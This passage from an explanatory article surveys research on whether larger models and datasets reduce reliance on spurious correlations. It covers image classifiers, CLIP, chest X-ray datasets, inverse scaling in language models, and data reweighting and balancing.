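These results don't contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose main finding concerns the reweighted loss. With the ordinary loss, neither team found that larger models did worse. Their stopping rules were also similar, in that neither team stopped early to protect the worst group. Pham and colleagues trained until accuracy on the training set was close to 100%, while Sagawa and colleagues trained for a fixed 50 passes on CelebA and to convergence on Waterbirds.

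Pretraining probably explains why size helped on Waterbirds in one study and not in the other. Sagawa and colleagues enlarged the Waterbirds model by adding random units on top of a fixed network, which gave it more capacity to memorise but no better information about the bird. When Pham and colleagues repeated this set-up with the ordinary loss, worst-group error levelled off at around 50%. A ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet has probably learned better features for recognising birds than a ResNet-18 has. In the example of 100 pictures, suppose the larger network misidentifies only 5% of the birds. Relying on the bird would then leave 5 pictures to memorise, while relying on the background would still leave 10, so even a model that can memorise everything would use the bird.

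Larger size can therefore increase reliance on spurious features, by making exceptions easier to memorise, or reduce it, by making the core feature easier to read. The gains from size were also modest compared with those from group labels. Pham and colleagues report 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for ordinary training, and cite 84.6% for group DRO, which uses group labels.

### Class balancing changes the trend

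LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments and found that the trend with size depends on how training handles unequal classes. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 people without blond hair for every blond person. Balancing the classes requires only the ordinary labels, so a developer can do it without knowing the spurious feature. LaBonte and colleagues compared several ways of doing so:

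- Subsetting discards examples from the larger class until the classes are equal.
- Upsampling shows examples from the smaller class more often, and upweighting multiplies their loss instead.
- Mixture balancing discards part of the larger class and upsamples the smaller one to make up the remaining difference.

One study fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 109 million parameters without stopping training early. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gain reached 12 percentage points among models that fit all their training data and 40 points among models that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew, with the most severe drop on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so a developer who looked only at the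 average would have missed the difference.

The suitable method depends on whether the exceptions are in the smaller or the larger class. Subsetting CelebA keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, subsetting discards about 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which is more than half of all the exceptions, and worst-group accuracy falls. Upsampling CelebA keeps every picture but shows the model each blond man nearly six times as often as a person from the larger class. With upsampling, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training, which LaBonte and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the repeated examples.

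The ResNets of Pham and colleagues improved much more with size on Waterbirds when the classes were balanced. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but left the trend flat, although ConvNeXt-V2, a newer family of image networks, did improve with size there. As models grew beyond the size needed to fit the whole training set, worst-group accuracy kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA but declined slightly on CivilComments, and LaBonte and colleagues don't know why.

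### Measurements on newer models

Experiments on larger and more recent models haven't found a consistent trend. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on identical datasets containing planted patterns. In one dataset, the pattern was that correct answers to questions about a passage included a date. In another, it was that correct answers to arithmetic problems lay between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. After training 162 models, they report that larger ones may be more robust, but they call this inconclusive. Accuracy didn't always fall when the pattern became more common, which makes any effect of size harder to see.

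*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) gave language models prompts containing 16 examples in which text length correlated with the label. Models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters all picked up the bias, and the effect did not change consistently with size. By contrast, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that larger models relied more on their knowledge when comparing two entities, though the order in which the prompt named the entities still affected every model.

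### Why size cannot replace data

A larger model can make better use of exceptions to a spurious correlation, but only if the training data contains them. If all 100 training pictures are typical, nothing in them favors the bird rule over the spurious one, whatever the model's size. A preference for the bird rule has to come from the training procedure or from pretraining, which is itself a source of data.

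A few more exceptions can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. Adding 15 exceptions to the original 100 pictures leaves 25 to memorise under the background rule and 23 under the bird rule, so the bird rule now requires less memorisation, even though the model still misreads a fifth of the birds. Results on vision-language models are consistent with this. Sarridis and colleagues found that model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on UrbanCars pictures where the background and the nearby object both matched the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54.

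The variety of exceptions matters as well as their number. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on a growing share of examples built around spurious patterns. As the number of different patterns increased, both models became more accurate on kinds of pattern missing from the fine-tuning data. But their accuracy on ordinary examples fell, possibly because they had learned new shortcuts from that data.

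## What larger image datasets removed and what they left

The best-known evidence that varied data makes models more robust comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and released in 2021. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training uses a contrastive loss, which adjusts the networks so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a tench", and picks the caption whose list is closest to the picture's.

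Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later replication of the ImageNet test set with slightly different crowdsourcing, while CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that years of research on training methods had brought no comparable gain. CLIP also held up better on sketches, artistic renditions, and objects photographed from unusual angles against random backgrounds. Because its training set was so much larger than ImageNet, CLIP became the main evidence cited for the claim that scale removes spurious correlations.

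### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on a shifted test set too, so a high score there may only reflect general accuracy. Effective robustness is the accuracy under a shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Researchers fit a curve $\beta$ to models trained on ImageNet, which gives the expected accuracy under the shift for each level of ordinary accuracy. For a new model $f$,

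$$E(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

If ImageNet models that score 75% on the ordinary test get 63% on the shifted one, a CLIP model that gets 75% on the ordinary test and 69% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of 6 points.

This is only indirect evidence about reliance on spurious correlations, because most shifts change several things at once. A sketch, for example, removes colour, texture and usually the background. Mixing random guesses into a model's answers can also raise its effective robustness while making the model less useful, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on both test sets.

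### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested five of them as possible causes.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | Random subsamples of the same training set | None |
| Captions during training | Captions or class labels for the same pictures | None |
| Wording of the test captions | Over a hundred combinations with a trained CLIP model | No more than from mixing in random guesses |
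| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures | Little or none |
| Training distribution | Flickr pictures instead of ImageNet pictures, with minimal use of text | Large gain |

They ruled out the number of pictures as the cause by citing earlier experiments, in which subsampling the training set changed accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with these texts and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both networks followed the usual ImageNet trend. Starting from OpenAI's text network, already trained on the 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

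To test the effect of the training distribution, the researchers used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces robust models. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it used no language model.

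Scale can mean more examples or more varied ones. In these results, adding pictures from the same source didn't help, but changing the source did. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use a wide range of pictures without labelling each one by hand. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the new pictures' greater diversity. That is plausible, but they compared sources without measuring diversity, so some other difference between the sources could be responsible.

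*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) found the same pattern for more specific changes. It compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on test pictures labelled for ten visual factors. CLIP models did better than expected from their overall accuracy on six factors, including texture, colour and object size. They did worse than expected on pose and on partly visible objects, and followed the same trend as other models on background. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, all followed one trend, while those trained on OpenAI's data followed another.

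Further training can undo some of the improvement. Tu and colleagues tested models on pictures whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. When one CLIP model named one of the two classes, it chose the shape's class 57.5% of the time, but only 40.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, it did so 56.1% of the time. The training method therefore mattered here, although the contrastive loss had added no effective robustness in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

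### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

CLIP relies on backgrounds when it classifies the birds in Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that an OpenAI CLIP model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. CLIP was not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so it must have learned this reliance from web pictures.

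*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual tests overstate CLIP's robustness because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. The paper introduces CounterAnimal, a test built around CLIP's weaknesses.

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations.
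2. They removed poor or ambiguous pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand.
3. They ran one small CLIP model, trained on 400 million LAION pictures, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds.
4. For each animal, they put the background with the highest accuracy in an easy group and the one with the lowest in a hard group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used to select the pictures recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Other CLIP models were also less accurate on the hard photographs. The table gives results for a smaller and a larger network, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, on five training sets. The DataComp and DFN sets are web data that their makers filtered for quality.

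| Training data | Smaller network, easy / hard | Gap | Larger network, easy / hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 73.1% / 56.6% | 16.5 | 85.4% / 70.3% | 15.1 |
| LAION, 400 million | 73.1% / 52.2% | 20.9 | 80.9% / 63.3% | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% / 53.2% | 20.0 | 82.2% / 66.3% | 16.0 |
| DataComp, 1 billion | 80.4% / 64.2% | 16.1 | 89.3% / 79.9% | 9.4 |
| DFN, 2 billion | 85.0% / 70.6% | 14.4 | 90.8% / 80.6% | 10.2 |

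Adding more images had the smallest effect. Increasing LAION from 400 million images to 2 billion narrowed the gap by about 1 point for the smaller network and 1.6 for the larger one. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the test photographs were selected using a model trained on the smaller LAION set. Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million images had smaller gaps than those trained on LAION's 2 billion. Filtering helped more. Models trained on DataComp had gaps 4 to 7 points smaller than those trained on the larger LAION set. Using a larger model also helped. Among models trained on LAION's 2 billion images, the gap was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the largest network tested.

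All ten models in the table had an error rate 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on the hard group as on the easy group, and with every training set the ratio was higher for the larger network. Larger networks and filtered data led to fewer mistakes on both groups, but the hard group's share of the mistakes didn't fall. Users benefit from fewer mistakes, but the shrinking gap is weak evidence that the models have stopped relying on backgrounds.

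ImageNet models had smaller gaps than CLIP models on this test. This doesn't mean they are more robust in general, since its pictures were chosen because a CLIP model struggled with them. ImageNet-A, one of the tests on which CLIP had looked good, has the opposite problem, because its makers selected pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

### How much of the gap comes from the background?

Animals photographed against the harder backgrounds may themselves be harder to recognize. A vulture photographed against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree may have its wings folded and be partly hidden by branches. If so, part of the CounterAnimal gap would remain after removing the backgrounds.

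Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* using a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture. They kept the animal, replaced everything else with grey, cropped the picture to the animal and ran CLIP again. The gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an additional input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

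The first comparison is more informative about backgrounds than the AlphaCLIP result, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background along with a signal to focus on the animal. The first comparison suggests that backgrounds account for at most about 40% of the gap for the model it tested. The true share may be lower because cropping also makes the animals appear closer in size. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are probably harder for other reasons too. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) goes further, attributing the drop mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species.

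Backgrounds clearly matter in other tests. The same masking procedure raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0% on Waterbirds and from 87.2% to 100% on UrbanCars. The accuracies after masking are somewhat optimistic, because the procedure used the correct answer to choose which outlined object to classify. Both datasets consist of composite pictures, so the background could vary without the pose changing.

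### An audit of CLIP's components

CounterAnimal tests only for reliance on backgrounds. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for unexpected features by examining CLIP's internal components. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's picture representation as a combination of a few components out of 30,000. Many of these components respond to something a person can recognise, such as clip art. For each component, they estimated how much the match between a picture and a class name would change if the component were switched off:

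$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the component's activation and $y$ is the matching score. They then looked for pictures that scored highly for a class they didn't belong to, and flagged components that contributed far more than they did on genuine members of the class.

After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they counted more than 220 failure cases of four kinds. Three kinds came from words with two meanings ("crane"), compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") and text visible in the picture. Only the fourth consisted of spurious visual correlations, so the total overstates how many of those they found. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from these misleading pictures. They were also better at telling real members from unrelated pictures, so the improvement may again partly reflect better general accuracy.

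Classifiers trained on CLIP's representation of pictures were more vulnerable to spurious visual features than CLIP's own matching of pictures to text. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of a CLIP model for skin lesions to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifier treated a reddish background as a sign of a harmless lesion, and adding red to the test pictures cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Randomly varying the component for redness during training reduced the drop from about 21 points to 5. A classifier trained on a narrow dataset can thus still learn a shortcut from the features of a model trained on broad data.

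### When a second dataset adds a correlation

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) identified 630 spurious links between a visual feature and an ImageNet class, such as water and otters. All 89 models tested did worse on pictures where the usual spurious features were weak or absent, and they mostly did poorly on the same classes. The researchers infer that the training data influence this kind of bias far more than the training method does.

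More pictures from the same source would leave these links in place. Adding pictures from a different source changes the mix, but it can also create a correlation that neither source had. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. The two columns on the right show the share of scans with each disease.

| Dataset | Scans | Pneumonia | Enlarged heart |
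|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 243,000 | 6.8% | 17.1% |
| CheXpert | 192,000 | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| NIH | 113,000 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| PadChest | 100,000 | 4.8% | 9.2% |

Scanners and local procedures leave traces in scans. Within MIMIC, these traces don't help predict which patients have pneumonia, because every scan comes from the same place. Once a developer adds the NIH scans, a scan with MIMIC's traces is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one with NIH's. The traces are easy to detect. A network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert scans from NIH and PadChest scans with 99.6% accuracy using only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded which hospital a scan came from almost perfectly, though they detected the disease with just 70% to 80% accuracy.

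Compton and colleagues trained one network on scans from a single hospital and another on those scans plus scans from a second hospital, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, which gave four groups. In 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%, adding the second hospital's scans reduced accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, even though the test included that hospital. The share rose to 51% when they kept the total number of scans fixed, so part of the benefit in the other cases came simply from having more scans.

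The changes in accuracy suggest that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be correctly guessed from the hospital alone and fell for the rest. The harm was usually greater when the disease was rarer in the added dataset. A network trained on fewer cases may also become less likely to report the disease at any hospital, which could explain part of this. Adding data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, despite large differences between hospitals, but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the shortcut.

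One remedy is to discard healthy patients' scans from one dataset until the disease is equally common in both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second dataset had done harm, but only 33 of those networks then beat the one trained on a single hospital. Where the second dataset had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data. So a second dataset helps most when adding it doesn't create a correlation between the disease and the hospital, or when the disease is easy enough to see that the correlation doesn't matter.

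### What averages hide

Models with higher ordinary accuracy often also have higher accuracy on shifted data, and when the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models lie almost on a straight line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, suggests that improving ordinary accuracy also makes models more robust. Some people take it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

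*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a majority group made up about 90% of the training data. Plotting the models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy produced a curve that bent more as the spurious correlation grew stronger. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. Suppose one model gets 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, while another gets 94% and 50%. The second model scores higher on a test with the original 90/10 mix (89.6% to 87%) but lower on an even mix (72% to 75%).

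The line can even slope downward, so that models with higher accuracy on ordinary data have lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the model memorises them. The model then relies on irrelevant ("nuisance") features, as it does when it memorises exceptions. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels, so the model may give weight to more of these features. These weights do little harm on ordinary data, but they can add up to a large error when the irrelevant features shift.

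Their theorem gives a lower limit on that error for a linear classifier. In a simplified case, the classifier gives equal weight $\tau$ to $k$ nuisance features, and the shift moves each of them against the classifier by $\gamma$ on average, with random variation of size $\sigma$. If $C$ is the classifier's highest score on unshifted data, the probability that the shift changes a correct positive answer is at least

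$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,\big(\gamma - C/(k\tau)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

provided that $C$ is no more than $k\tau\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 5\tau$, the limit is 46% for 20 nuisance features and over 99.9% for 100.

In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, more data raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift when the labels were clean, whereas with wrong labels it raised the first and lowered the second. They also trained over 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region was correlated with the label. Among networks that had memorised wrong labels, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted data. They did better when the labels were clean, or when early stopping or a stronger penalty had prevented memorisation. The result applies to large noisy datasets only if training fits the noise and the shift works against the weights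 the model has learned.

Average accuracy on a test set can also hide failures of this kind. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, which searches shifted test sets for examples on which models that are usually more accurate do worse. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models for the search, and the team separated out examples that are simply hard to classify. In widely used benchmarks, OODSelect found such subsets even where models that were more accurate on the original distribution were also more accurate on the full shifted test set (a pattern called accuracy on the line). Some of these subsets contained more than half of the shifted examples.

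A search through enough subsets could turn up some of these reversals by chance. But the selected examples had something recognisable in common, which supports the result because a chance selection usually wouldn't. Effective robustness can also hide such reversals, because it compares averages over whole test sets. A CLIP model can lie well above the ImageNet trend on a test set and still do worse than a less accurate model on one group of its pictures.

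## How spurious cues scale in language models

A language model can pick up a spurious correlation from its training text or from the prompt, because a prompt with sample answers works like a very small dataset. Larger models are generally better at finding patterns in both, including ones the user wants them to ignore.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes. No entry won a higher prize, partly because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. The contest covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute differed by a factor of about 100,000. Human contractors agreed with the intended answers at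 least 98% of the time on every task. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the probable cause of the failure.

| Probable cause | Tasks | Example of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | 4 | Ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when the prompt asks for "heavy" |
| Training text contains the same mistake | 1 | Rejecting a valid argument (if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet) |
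| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Choosing "dog" when the question asks what a beagle is not |
| Sample answers share a misleading pattern | 2 | Judging a bet by its outcome |

Only the last row involves a spurious correlation within the prompt, but the first is similar. In ordinary text, "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always continues with "fonder", so the phrase is a reliable cue until someone asks for a different ending. Because such requests are rare in training text, a model can get better at predicting that text while relying more on the phrase.

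In these comparisons, "larger" meant more training compute, whether from more parameters or more training text. McKenzie and colleagues also followed Anthropic models of fixed size through training, up to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On three of the tasks, accuracy fell during training for models of every size. On several others, large models first improved and then got worse.

### A misleading pattern in the prompt

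One of the three tasks was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten bets and the correct answer for each. In the first, a player has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. The bet's expected value, meaning its average result over many repetitions, is

$$0.91 \times (-900) + 0.09 \times 5 = -818.55$$

The player loses, and the sample answer is that taking the bet was wrong. The second bet has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250, for an expected value of $173.50. The player wins, and the sample answer is that taking the bet was right. In all ten samples, the player wins if the bet was good and loses if it was bad.

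In the final question, the outcome no longer matches the expected value. A player takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected value is −$46.70, so taking the bet was wrong, but a model that judges by outcomes will answer that it was right.

All ten sample answers are correct, but they fit "Was the expected value positive?" and "Did the player win?" equally well, because the two questions have the same answer in every sample. The task's author chose the samples this way, but it can also happen by chance. If 90% of bets turn out as expected, ten randomly chosen samples will contain no exception about 35% of the time. With 50 samples, that falls to about 0.5%.

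Small models answered roughly at random. Accuracy fell below chance at around $10^{22}$ training operations, apparently because models had become able to detect the pattern in the outcomes but could not avoid using it.

### When the trend turned upward

Some of these declines reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. It rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four. The two tasks with misleading sample answers were not among those four.

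Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor would be identifying who won. The explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it. The recovery was also incomplete, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

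They then put one solved example of the same task before each question. Three of the four remaining declines became U-shaped and the fourth became flat, and the largest model improved on all four. A solved example can help distinguish the real task from the distractor task because the two may give different answers. Even so, on six of the ten tasks with U-shaped or flat trends, the 540-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest model or not much better. Adding written reasoning to the example helped more. Accuracy then rose with size on four tasks, and models of every size were almost perfectly accurate on the argument about John's pet.

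More examples do not always help, though. McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples and found that most trends improved, but on a task about rounding numbers, the extra examples made every model they tested less accurate.

OpenAI's GPT-4 also had mixed results. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got every question right. On Memo Trap, the task with the altered sayings, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model, which counts against the strong form of the claim about scale.

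More recently, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, they found that longer reasoning did little harm on the Prize tasks. This result is about reasoning length, so it doesn't show whether larger models still do worse on those tasks. They also tested models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

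### Predicting grades with more reasoning

Because the old tasks showed so little, Gema and colleagues built new ones. In one, models used real data to predict a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10 from features such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades, accounting for about 53% of their variation. Several other features had little or no correlation with grades.

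In the first tests, the researchers gave the models no sample students and asked them for different amounts of reasoning. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. As its reasoning grew longer, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 also got worse. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, improved with longer reasoning, and the other four models had no clear trend. When models chose their own reasoning length, the effect was weaker, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did clearly worse on their longer attempts.

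These correlations between features and predictions are an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on spurious features. If students who study more are also more stressed, predictions based only on study hours will still correlate with stress. But the growing errors suggest that some models did give weight to the wrong features.

Adding 8 or 16 sample students with their grades reduced every model's error. Longer reasoning then made little difference for eight of the nine models, but o3-mini still got worse. The written reasoning suggests that the models looked for the sample students most similar to the one in question. Without samples, a model has only general assumptions about what affects grades, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to rely too heavily on plausible ones about sleep. The sample students were also chosen at random, not to create a misleading pattern like the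 one in Hindsight Neglect.

Familiar wording can also be a spurious cue. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, they mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and began its usual complicated calculation. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added irrelevant material, probably because this made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

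### Reweighting the training text

Developers can also try to remove spurious correlations before training. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this for thousands of words at once. In SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label, although the word alone should not reveal whether one sentence contradicts another.

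Their method gives each training example $i$ a weight $q_i$, chosen so that every label has as nearly as possible an equal share of the weight for every word $j$:

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{example } i \text{ contains word } j \text{ and has label } y]}{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{example } i \text{ contains word } j]} = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

They applied it to SNLI, to QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may answer them) and to QQP (pairs of questions that may be duplicates). The table gives the average distance from the target label shares before and after reweighting. The figures for word pairs come from 200 random pairs of adjacent words in each dataset.

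| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The correlations with single words became weaker, but those with word pairs became stronger. (On a fourth dataset, MultiNLI, the method made even the single-word correlations worse, perhaps because they were weak to begin with.)

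The word "nobody" illustrates a possible reason. SNLI has three labels, so balancing them would require giving the 13 exceptions two thirds of the word's total weight. If no other word mattered, each exception would have to count as much as 364 ordinary examples. Any unusual phrase in one of those 13 sentences would then seem to predict the sentence's label.

Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the original and the reweighted data. For the words most strongly tied to each label, they compared accuracy on test examples where the word had its usual label with accuracy where it did not. On SNLI, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was at most about $10^{-23}$ with the original data and about $10^{-14}$ with the reweighted data, so the evidence of bias was weaker after reweighting but still overwhelming. On QNLI, the original models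 showed little bias and the reweighted ones showed no clear bias.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were also biased. One possible explanation is that the networks recover the single-word correlation through the word pairs. Another is that the data lacks variety, since reweighting 13 sentences doesn't add new ones. A large network can memorise those 13, as image networks seem to do with reweighted exceptions in Waterbirds.

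These probabilities measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias, and examples with unusual labels may also be harder or of lower quality. So the experiment doesn't show how much the models still relied on spurious cues. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from models. Their result counts most strongly against reweighting, which adds no new sentences.

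### Adding examples that break the shortcut

Writing new distinguishing examples avoids the problem of variety, though such examples are easier to write with artificial data. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small networks of the type used in language models on logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the network must decide whether a given statement follows from them.

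In randomly generated problems, superficial features can partly predict the answer. The number of times the queried statement appears correlated at 0.431 with whether it could be proved. Vompa and Tammet therefore paired problems with nearly identical ones that had the opposite answer.

1. If the statement is provable, remove facts or rules until it no longer is.
2. If it isn't provable, add one rule that completes a proof.
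3. Add or remove other material so that counts and complexity stay nearly the same.

The correlation was −0.298 among the new problems and 0.078 in the combined dataset. The correlation with the number of rules fell from 0.277 to 0.019.

The effect of balancing the data depended on whether the networks also trained on written step-by-step proofs, even though the test asked for an immediate answer. With the proofs, balancing raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on problems from a different generator and by 9.2 points on deeper problems, which needed longer chains of deduction than any in training. Without the proofs, the changes were −0.6 and 2.2 points, although balancing did help on problems that were both larger and deeper. Vompa and Tammet suggest that removing a shortcut can leave a network with nothing it can learn from. The written proofs give it another way to reduce its training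 loss.

With both measures in place, increasing model size also helped. With the amount of data fixed, going from 8 to 128 layers made immediate answers as accurate as written-out reasoning on problems no deeper than those in training. On deeper problems, written-out reasoning remained better. Both measures are harder to apply to natural text, because nobody can list its superficial features as completely or produce a nearly identical counterpart to every paragraph.

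### Fine-tuning with planted patterns

Fine-tuning on a misleading pattern sometimes does surprisingly little damage. Shuieh and colleagues had inconclusive results on model size, but they also compared three ways of fine-tuning Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) use both good and bad answers. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary test questions when 10% or 90% of the training examples contained a planted misleading pattern.

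| Planted pattern in good answers | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answer between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Answer about a passage includes a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Answer comes from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

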